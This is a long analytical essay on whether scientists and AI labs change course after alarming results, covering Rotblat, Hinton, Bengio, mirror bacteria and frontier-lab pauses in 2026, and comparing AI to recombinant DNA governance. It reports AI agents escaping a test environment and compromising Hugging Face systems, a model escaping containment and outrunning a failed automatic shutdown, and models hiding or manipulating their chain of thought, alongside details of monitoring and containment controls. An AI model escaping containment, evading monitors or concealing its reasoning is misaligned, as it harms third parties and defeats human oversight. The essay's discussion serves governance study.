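In *Rotblat Account*, taken from an essay he wrote forty years later, Rotblat recalls a dinner in March 1944 with General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project. Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year, it became clear that Germany had abandoned its own bomb project. Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve, almost seven months before the first nuclear test.

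He changed course because he had lost his reason for building the bomb. No demonstration had alarmed him, and the bomb was no more dangerous in December than in March. He spent the rest of his academic career applying nuclear physics to medicine, and he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists discussed the danger of nuclear weapons. His change easily passes the five-year test.

Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls Rotblat the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds once Germany's failure to build a bomb was clear. Rotblat writes that colleagues most often said they stayed out of curiosity. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right before debating how to use the bomb, much as Oppenheimer said of "technically sweet" problems. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the work should stop but feared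 for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide.

This is one man's account of other people's motives, and he was not a neutral judge. His colleagues also had little chance to follow his example, because they didn't know why he had left. Security officers had compiled a false case that he was a Soviet spy, and although they admitted it was worthless, they forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

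Even after changing course, Rotblat wrote that he could not guarantee he would behave differently if a similar situation arose.

### Redmon, Hinton and Bengio

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, a popular program that finds and labels objects in images quickly enough to work on live video. In February 2020 he wrote on Twitter that he loved computer vision research but had stopped doing it because its military uses and the threat to privacy had become "impossible to ignore". He was reacting to how people used his work, several years after he first demonstrated it. Other developers kept improving the technology, releasing a fourth version of YOLO in April and a program called YOLOv5 in June.

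Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies much of modern AI, left Google in May 2023, at 75. In interviews that spring, he said he had long expected computers to need decades to match the human mind, but recent chatbots had changed his view. He had also come to think digital systems might learn better than brains, partly because many copies of a program can share what each one learns.

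Hinton said he had left Google so that he could talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he thought had acted responsibly. He also mentioned his age. His departure was therefore not mainly a protest, and he had less to lose by leaving than someone starting a career. After he left, Google released Gemini, its new flagship model, that December.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, stayed in research but turned to AI safety. According to TIME, he had a "visceral" reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and needed the whole winter and much of the spring to adjust to how quickly AI might surpass people. In 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is trying to build safe AI that does not act on its own. He also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries support, according to *The Montreal Pivot* (2025).

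In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio describes what had kept him from taking the danger seriously, though he rejects a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. For most of his career, his results had seemed so far from human abilities that he did not think about harmful uses. He had also seen his research as a beautiful pursuit of knowledge, mostly detached from society, an attitude he calls wrong and short-sighted in the essay. He told TIME that it was "very challenging psychologically" to realize that work he had expected to benefit humanity might be catastrophic.

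Bengio uses such obstacles to help explain why AI researchers with similar values disagree so strongly about the risks. If he is right, builders have a motive to overlook danger, and their calm is weak evidence of safety. But psychology can explain alarm just as easily, and explaining either reaction doesn't settle whether it is justified. Someone shaken by a chatbot's fluency may overestimate its abilities, and a researcher who wants to matter may like the idea of having helped create something world-changing.

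Hinton and Bengio were both alarmed by systems that other people had built, partly on ideas they had helped develop. They were insiders, but their alarm is poor evidence of how builders react to their own demonstrations.

In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives joined Hinton and Bengio in signing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The signers included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies went on training more capable models. Yann LeCun, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, with Hinton and Bengio, publicly rejected their fears.

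### A drug company tests its own software

Researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, used machine learning to look for medicines. They had given little thought to misuse until a Swiss government laboratory invited them to speak at a conference on the subject. They were alarmed when a test they ran to prepare for the talk produced, within hours, thousands of molecules that their software predicted would be highly toxic, including known chemical weapons.

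The researchers did not make any of the molecules. In March 2022, they and two outside specialists described the experiment in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* but withheld the dangerous details. They called for ethics training, a way to report suspected misuse and tighter control over access to such software. They also admitted that although they could erase the molecules, people would still know how to generate them again.

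The researchers kept using AI to discover drugs. They mainly changed how they talked about their work and what they disclosed. Their recommendations weren't binding on anyone else, and turning a list of predicted molecules into a usable weapon would still take much more work. But the case does show that builders can be surprised by an ability their system already has, since these researchers learned of it only when someone asked them to look.

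### Giving up mirror-image bacteria

Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Some biologists had hoped to make one, partly to learn how life works.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognize these bacteria and that the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. The bacteria might therefore spread widely and cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants. The group asked researchers not to create them and funders not to support the attempt. Some of its members had worked toward creating mirror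 bacteria themselves, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who stopped that work.

The group raised this alarm before any mirror bacterium existed, and they expected that making one would take at least another decade. Careful analysis, rather than a startling demonstration, changed these scientists' plans. The same was true of Paul Berg in 1971, but the mirror-life group had more time and tried from the start to persuade the whole field.

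They were also giving up a goal that would have been hard to achieve and had few practical uses. Mirror-image proteins are more useful because the body breaks them down slowly, so they might make longer-lasting drugs. At scientific meetings in 2025, researchers argued about which steps toward a mirror cell should still be allowed and where restrictions would start to block harmless work. As of December 2026, the warning is only two years old, too recent for the five-year test. Restraint will also become harder to maintain if researchers overcome the remaining technical obstacles.

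### Leaving, redirecting and changing the rules

Leaving is the clearest sign of conviction when the researcher sacrifices a lot to do it. Resigning is a bigger sacrifice than signing a letter, which more than 1,300 frontier lab employees did in July 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher who resigned that September gave up his unvested shares. But a large project can usually replace one person. Nobody has shown that Rotblat's absence delayed the atomic bomb, and Redmon's departure did not stop new versions of YOLO.

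Moving to safety research can have a larger effect than resigning. Suppose that 95 researchers in a field make AI more capable and five make it safer. If one of the 95 resigns, the capability group shrinks by about 1 percent. If that person moves to safety instead, the safety group also grows by 20 percent. This calculation assumes that the newcomer is as useful as the others, that nobody fills the vacancy, and that safety work does not speed up the technology, which it sometimes does.

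Only a change in the rules affects people who are not worried. A funder that refuses to pay for mirror bacteria can stop a biologist who thinks the danger is imaginary. Such rules require broad agreement, which may be easiest to reach before anyone has a result to publish or a product to sell. The mirror-life group acted at that stage, but Hinton and Bengio spoke out after companies had invested billions of dollars in the systems that worried them.

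### Why famous conversions are a poor guide

Famous cases such as those of Rotblat, Hinton and Bengio are useless for estimating how many scientists change course. Suppose a field has 10,000 researchers, and reporters write about only the five most prominent ones who turn against their own work. The public would read about five people whether 1 percent of the field (100 people) or 10 percent (1,000 people) changed course.

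AIWI collected 22 whistleblower cases at AI and technology companies, 16 of them anonymous. The collection leaves out employees who had similar worries and said nothing. Some of the whistleblowers stayed at their companies and others founded new organizations. AIWI reports that one person's testimony influenced British and European internet laws.

People who become less worried are also easier to overlook, because a scientist who decides that a danger was exaggerated and goes back to work seldom makes the news. To learn how common each change is, someone would have to choose researchers before a demonstration, record what they were working on, and check again years later, including on those who had left the field.

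## Current observation: what AI companies said and did in 2026

Nobody has followed a group of AI researchers in this way, but on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand of them publicly said they were worried. Their employers' announcements over the next four months show how the companies behaved.

### What the July letter asked for

Staff at frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They were worried about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, and saw "a real risk" that capabilities would soon grow too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The letter had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. The letter's website later listed 1,171, while Fortune put the total above 1,300.

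They asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and they promised nothing about their own work. The biologists of 1974, by contrast, named the experiments they wanted people to postpone.

Some signers, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, could have slowed their own companies. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter, so their employees risked little by signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, added a comment that labs should start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

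### A builder alarmed by his own result

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had been alarmed for three years by his own team's reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering. In his September 6 essay, *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls the first results, in mid-2023, that convinced the team it could scale up these models. He and a colleague spent that night at the office, trying to absorb "the sobering fact" that they would see machines meaningfully smarter than themselves, and wondering how to alert people.

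While developing these models, OpenAI took the unusual precaution of trying not to train their written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, itself. This reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat or deceive, and training that rewards only the outcome does not directly encourage a model to hide such a plan there. OpenAI also hid the reasoning from users of its first such product to reduce the pressure to clean it up. Hiding it also made the model harder for rivals to copy, which Pachocki calls a secondary reason.

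OpenAI has since tried to keep to this rule through several generations of models, but the rule protects less than it used to. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and OpenAI often has to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down.

Pachocki's team kept building such models despite the alarm. He writes that OpenAI is directing its research toward *recursive self-improvement* (AI that builds better AI) because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. In the same essay, he concludes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies agree on shared safety standards. The same day, according to Axios'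 *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern".

### Worry about speed and worry about accidents

About a week later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The other was an accident OpenAI had disclosed in July, in which some of its agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

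The accident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei was concerned that a group of agents with the same faults and greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He urged every frontier lab to act as if the accident had been its own. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed security incidents involving their models by August 10, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

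After an accident, a company can stop the affected work, make repairs and start again. But if it pauses because progress is too fast, no single repair can solve the problem, so there is no obvious point at which to resume.

In 2023, Amodei thought slowing down made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behavior. He now considers current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants companies to pace development, meaning that they should take enough time to make each model safe and outsiders should confirm they have done so, but he does not want them to halt training.

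On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced that he was leaving because he did not want to contribute to a race with OpenAI to build systems that might be impossible to control. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him and put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. But Hubinger also said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, and he stayed at the company. People who are about equally alarmed can behave very differently, depending on whether they think their company is reducing the danger or adding to it.

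In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported alarm about specific models, drawing on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, and that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. An Anthropic mathematician had used one such model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open for more than 150 years. Some insiders thought researchers would learn to control these models, while others wanted companies to stop training new ones.

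These employees' reaction fits the premise that striking demonstrations alarm the people who build them. But the sources were anonymous, and "many" could mean a tenth of the staff or most of it. By late November the shock had led to debates about keeping future models inside the companies or not training them at all, but no company had announced either policy.

### What made companies stop

OpenAI and Anthropic did stop or delay some work in 2026, usually after something had gone wrong:

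| 2026 | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | The Hugging Face accident |
| August 7 | OpenAI | Work on its Astra model that did not meet stricter security rules | Tests could not rule out "critical" hacking ability |
| Announced August 18 | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest planned run | The accident, the Astra tests and rapid internal progress |
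| Announced September 25, ended October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access on September 20 |
| Announced in November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | More time for security and alignment |

#### August

OpenAI's decision about Astra followed a rule it had written before it had any such model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, required it to slow development at the "critical" level until it had the right safeguards. Early conversion into routines should work this way, with the company deciding what to do before it has a new model to sell.

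OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. The pause covered only the latest models intended for release. It was still the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

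OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models were reaching the levels at which the old version required the company to act. A looser framework would be a sign of drift, but OpenAI introduced stricter security rules that August, so the new framework could also be stricter.

Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards, if followed, made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) called the two companies' positions a reversal of their usual roles, but added that "neither is stopping".

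#### September

The September pause began after an internal research model got out of a restricted environment. OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and someone acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI gave up on training that model and planned to start a new one with better alignment.

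OpenAI said it would resume work only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again, according to *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press story published by KQED. The company set the conditions for resuming and decided when it had met them. It resumed training on October 1, less than a week after announcing the pause.

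#### Anthropic's delay

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay.

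That makes it the best evidence from 2026 that general worry about the future can change what a frontier lab does. But the evidence comes from the company itself, and the motives were probably mixed. The weights are among Anthropic's most valuable assets, so it would have wanted to protect them from theft even if it did not fear the model.

### Containment changed the most

Before the summer, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on coding agents used by its staff and on its largest reinforcement learning runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. By August 18 it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol, one of its models. The first stage of the new system inspects a model's internal activity at every step and passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If they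 find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing as the work being monitored. The company has to keep using this extra computing for as long as the rule lasts, which makes the rule better evidence of commitment than a pause that ends after two weeks.

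The September escape, about a month after OpenAI announced stricter isolation, was an early test of these measures. The alarm worked quickly, but the shutdown did not.

OpenAI went further when it resumed training in October, barring frontier models from the internet during training, according to a Reuters story in KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires a review before staff can use a model outside research, and another before release. If monitors detect that a model in training has reached the internet, the job should stop automatically, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The automatic stop addresses the part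 of the system that failed in September, but only another emergency or a realistic drill will show whether it works.

OpenAI also wants researchers to write down why a training run is safe before they continue it. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that these documents eventually become *safety cases*, the structured arguments from evidence that engineers use in aviation and nuclear power. The paper calls this an "aspirational north star" and concedes that AI will be harder to analyze, because each new level of ability brings behavior that nobody planned. Safety cases will mean little if every run passes, but if OpenAI cancelled a run because the argument was too weak, that would be good evidence that they matter.

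### Outside scrutiny increased, with limits

The summer's alarm strengthened an existing practice of letting outsiders examine frontier labs. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. The companies also decided which private information METR could publish.

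In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same on September 12. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six METR staff members had this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

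OpenAI moved more cautiously. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 22 the company published principles for outside assessors, which included giving it time to fix problems before anyone made them public. Such a delay can keep attackers from exploiting a weakness, but it can also let a company announce the fix along with the problem.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups in November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The published terms of two of them show how limited the first phase is:

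- A team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the team may publicly explain the limits on its work.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behavior, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

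NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought this fell far short of Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but agreed that it had not kept the promise. An assessor with a fixed assignment can answer the question that the company agreed to, but someone with an employee's access might notice a problem that neither the assessor nor the company had thought of. A narrow pilot is a reasonable start if OpenAI expands it.

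Outside evaluators have already reported findings that the companies probably did not want. In October METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. In November METR concluded, after reviewing Anthropic's August risk report, that the company had understated how much its progress was accelerating. Evaluators who depended too heavily on the companies' goodwill might not have reported these findings.

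#### Three dismissals

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation found they had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests before safety, according to the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

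Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. A company has good reason to protect its secrets, even from friendly evaluators. But the researchers also warned that messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because other employees may not know exactly what the rules allow. The terms OpenAI published in November include a section on assessors' discussions with employees. Clear rules would help reduce the fear of disagreeing openly, if employees trust them.

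#### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for similar measures but has not required them by law. On September 29, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

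The accord matters most for companies that had not already volunteered for outside scrutiny. It may also have given OpenAI an easier target to meet. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling its accord commitments and did not mention Altman's stronger promise.

### Releases continued

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after saying that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in the model. Pachocki described the released model as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but three days after the release he wrote that OpenAI could rely less and less on reading the reasoning of Astra-class models. In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

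The companies have changed who gets a new model first more than how often they release one. Both now offer some models to selected partners before other customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview.

Mills's sources say both companies also have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. This is at most weak evidence of restraint, because companies have always had unfinished products better than the ones on sale. Holding back a model for years after it was ready to sell would be much stronger evidence.

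Keeping a model inside the company also offers less protection than it did with GPT-2, when OpenAI was worried about misuse by outsiders. Unreleased models caused both the Hugging Face accident and the September escape, so delaying their release could not have prevented either. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills. Reserving the strongest models for internal use, as some employees want, would reduce misuse by outsiders, but employees would still have to control the models.

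### Development sped up

The researchers who signed the July letter worried about acceleration, and later evidence suggests they were right to expect it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimates that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributes most of the speedup to AI's help with the research.

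OpenAI's pretraining also accelerated. In late November the company published a record of its models' *loss*, a measure of their error in predicting text they had not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from these figures that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Lower loss does not translate directly into greater abilities, so the models were not necessarily becoming useful or dangerous seven times faster.

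Development might have gone even faster without the pauses, but these findings show that whatever the companies gave up was too little to bring the pace back to its earlier level.

A delay can set a company back against its rivals and still leave it moving faster than before. Suppose a lab used to need 24 weeks to get from one model to the next, and AI assistance has cut this to 12. A six-week delay would lengthen that to 18 weeks, which is a serious handicap if its rival doesn't wait, but still a quarter less time than the lab needed before AI assistance.

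Anthropic has promised a smaller delay, of 14 days, between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research to make later models more capable. In the example, this would bring the total to 20 weeks. Amodei describes the rule as experimental and as a small first step toward a speed limit. But it directly addresses the cause of the acceleration, which delaying the model's release to customers would not.

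### Can one company slow down alone?

The companies' main defense is competition. The July signers wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a plan by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman to set limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Labs would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. If all labs followed the same rules, a careful lab would not fall behind a careless one. The proposal does not specify where the limits should be or how a lab would qualify to cross them.

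This is the problem in the two-lab game, and governments add to it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September, "We can't pause," because China would not. Amodei also worries about authoritarian states building powerful AI first. He points out that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult and would need government support. TechSpot reports that the calls for a slowdown have already contributed to an antitrust lawsuit.

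The events of 2026 support only a weaker version of this defense. OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some work on their own, and both remained at the frontier. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 16 days after it announced its August pause. A lab can therefore lose a few weeks and stay at the frontier. No frontier lab has tried a six-month slowdown, which would be riskier because, according to Amodei, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

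Competition for staff can also favor caution. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that even more researchers would have left OpenAI if it had not paused in August. The company had recently lost its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, and several other people who had worked on safety or ethics. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes using this pressure deliberately. When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

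Embedded evaluators show both the strength and the limits of this method. Anthropic promised to have them, and Altman then made the same promise for OpenAI, although no law required it. But the program OpenAI set up was narrower than Anthropic's.

Critics say the companies are willing to give up much less than their warnings call for. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to influence its rivals, and so speeds up the race it wants to make safer. He considers the safety practices others copy from Anthropic still "woefully inadequate". Several employees at frontier labs told Mills that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

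Alex Bores, a New York legislator, compared what companies say with what they lobby for, pointing to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. This is a serious objection, because a company that cannot slow down alone should welcome rules that also bind its rivals. A company might still have good reasons to oppose a particular bill, and OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments do not yet require. Amodei is more consistent on this point, because he wants a federal law that sets minimum requirements and leaves states free to go further in most areas.

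The disagreement is largely about what one company's delay would achieve. Someone who puts the chance of human extinction at 10 percent should be willing to lose much more than six weeks if doing so would appreciably reduce that risk. The companies reply that a delay would not reduce it, because their rivals would carry on. Coxon thinks that the race itself is the danger, and that each company in it pushes the others to move faster. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing how rivals respond when one lab slows down, which requires reliable information about how fast each lab is moving.

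The companies are reluctant to share some of that information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about the company's acceleration, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up too. Information that would let rivals trust one another may therefore also help them go faster. Letting evaluators see the evidence and publish only their conclusions partly solves this problem. OpenAI, by contrast, published its pretraining record, partly to help establish a common measure of progress.

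### Too recent to call lasting

None of the changes that followed the July letter can pass the five-year test before 2031. A few have passed the easier test of surviving the next comparable result. OpenAI's wider monitoring was still in place after the September escape, and the company kept its ban on internet access during frontier training through the release of GPT-6.2 in November. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI had good reason to be careful while Congress and foreign governments were asking about its accidents.

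Anthropic's 14-day wait is only days old. The six-week delay applied to one model. Amodei said he would extend that delay if necessary, but he has not promised to repeat it. The accord's first deadline is more than three weeks away.

OpenAI's pilots with outside assessors will provide an earlier test. If the pilots began when the groups announced them, Transluce's six-week pilot will end around Christmas and Apollo Research's four-month pilot will end in mid-March. OpenAI will then have to decide whether to let outsiders stay and how much more to show them.

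## Comparison: do the biology cases apply to AI companies?

The recombinant DNA controls have a fifty-year record, while the AI companies' new precautions are at most a few months old. If frontier labs are enough like the laboratories of the 1970s, the history of the DNA controls is a rough forecast of how the AI precautions will develop.

### Why the comparison might hold

Specialists were the first to raise the alarm in both fields. Berg later wrote in *Nature* that scientists had warned about recombinant DNA before politicians, religious groups or journalists did. The people who warned about automated AI research in 2026 included chief scientists at companies doing that research. They also had better evidence than the biologists had in 1974, because the Hugging Face accident had already happened, while nobody had seen what the biologists feared.

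In both cases, a small group could act. Cernea Clark (2025) writes in *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* that only a handful of laboratories in the world could do the work biologists debated in 1975. Similarly, only a few companies train the most capable AI models.

In biology, the temporary caution of 1974 became routine procedure. OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs could last in the same way, since it doesn't depend on anyone staying worried.

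Some AI companies have also made promises specific enough for regulators to adopt. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) argues that the 1975 statement could become NIH policy because the scientists had committed themselves to specific restrictions. Anthropic has similarly promised to wait 14 days before using a more capable model in research, and Amodei wants a law requiring every frontier company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The July letter contained no promises, so it gave regulators nothing similar to adopt.

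### Berg's reason for doubt

Berg also pointed out that the geneticists had an advantage because most of them worked in public institutions, so they could meet and voice their opinions, while economic self-interest complicates many other disputes about science and technology. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* reports this argument and applies it to AI, where most researchers work for private companies.

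An appeal much like the 1974 letter has already failed in AI. In March 2023 more than 10,000 people signed a letter that cited principles AI researchers had drawn up at Asilomar in 2017 and urged all labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. No frontier lab agreed. Berg and several of his co-signers could halt experiments in their own laboratories, but an AI researcher who signs a letter usually can't halt an employer's training run.

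However, the contrast between public and private research is less sharp than it seems. Stanford applied for its patent during the 1974 halt, and Yi writes that the frog DNA experiment of 1973 encouraged entrepreneurs as well as alarming biologists. Biotechnology companies later followed NIH rules that did not bind them, because they feared lawsuits. Companies can therefore keep up precautions for years, as long as dropping them would hurt the company.

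### Seven differences

| Factor | Recombinant DNA in the 1970s | Frontier AI in 2026 | Does it favor lasting change in AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly the NIH, which could withhold grants | Investors and customers | No |
| Groups able to do the work | A handful at first, then many | A few at the frontier | Yes, while training stays expensive |
| Commercial value | Promising, but no products yet | Large and immediate | No |
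| Secrecy | Reporters attended the main debate | Companies control most of what outsiders see | No, though outside evaluators help |
| Measuring the danger | Researchers could test particular fears on mice | No test can show that a model is safe | It could help or hurt |
| International rivalry | Researchers abroad joined the halt | American officials fear losing to China | No |
| Competition law | Little obstacle to a research halt | Agreements to slow down may be illegal | No for private pacts |

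The NIH had authority as well as money. The National Library of Medicine notes that biologists were already used to guidance from NIH committees. Those committees also had no product to sell. Investors in an AI company can withdraw their money too, but they would probably do so sooner over lost sales than over a neglected precaution.

About 15 percent of the people at the 1975 Asilomar conference came from the media. Many scientists feared that public debate would hold back their field, but Berg thought the openness had encouraged responsible discussion. By contrast, much of what the public knows about the arguments inside OpenAI and Anthropic comes from anonymous sources.

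The difficulty of measuring AI's dangers could help precautions last or undermine them. Biologists relaxed their rules partly because mice exposed to altered bacteria stayed healthy. AI companies may never get such reassuring evidence, so they may never have a good reason to drop their precautions. But without a clear measure of danger, a company can keep insisting that its models are not yet dangerous enough to justify stopping.

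### What competition law allows

On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. They argue that the companies made an illegal pact when their leaders publicly backed Amodei's call for a slowdown, and that slower progress makes subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress for regulation.

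Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to cover certain conversations about safety. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He was giving a personal opinion, and worried that the combination would protect established companies from new competitors (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). But some senators tried to add an exemption to a defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

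The companies may not need an antitrust exemption. Antitrust experts considered whether rivals could agree to slow down for safety in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department reviews a plan in advance. One doubted that a court could accept safety as a justification for weaker competition. Another warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

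The law is therefore a serious obstacle to a private agreement among AI companies like the flu researchers' 2012 moratorium. Each company can still decide on its own to slow down, and Congress can still require all of them to do so.

### Who should decide

The people who build a technology know it best, which is the main argument for letting them regulate it. In 1975 few outsiders could have judged which experiments were riskiest, and the scientists' guidelines were easier to revise than a law would have been. AI changes faster still, and a model's builders learn about its faults before anyone else.

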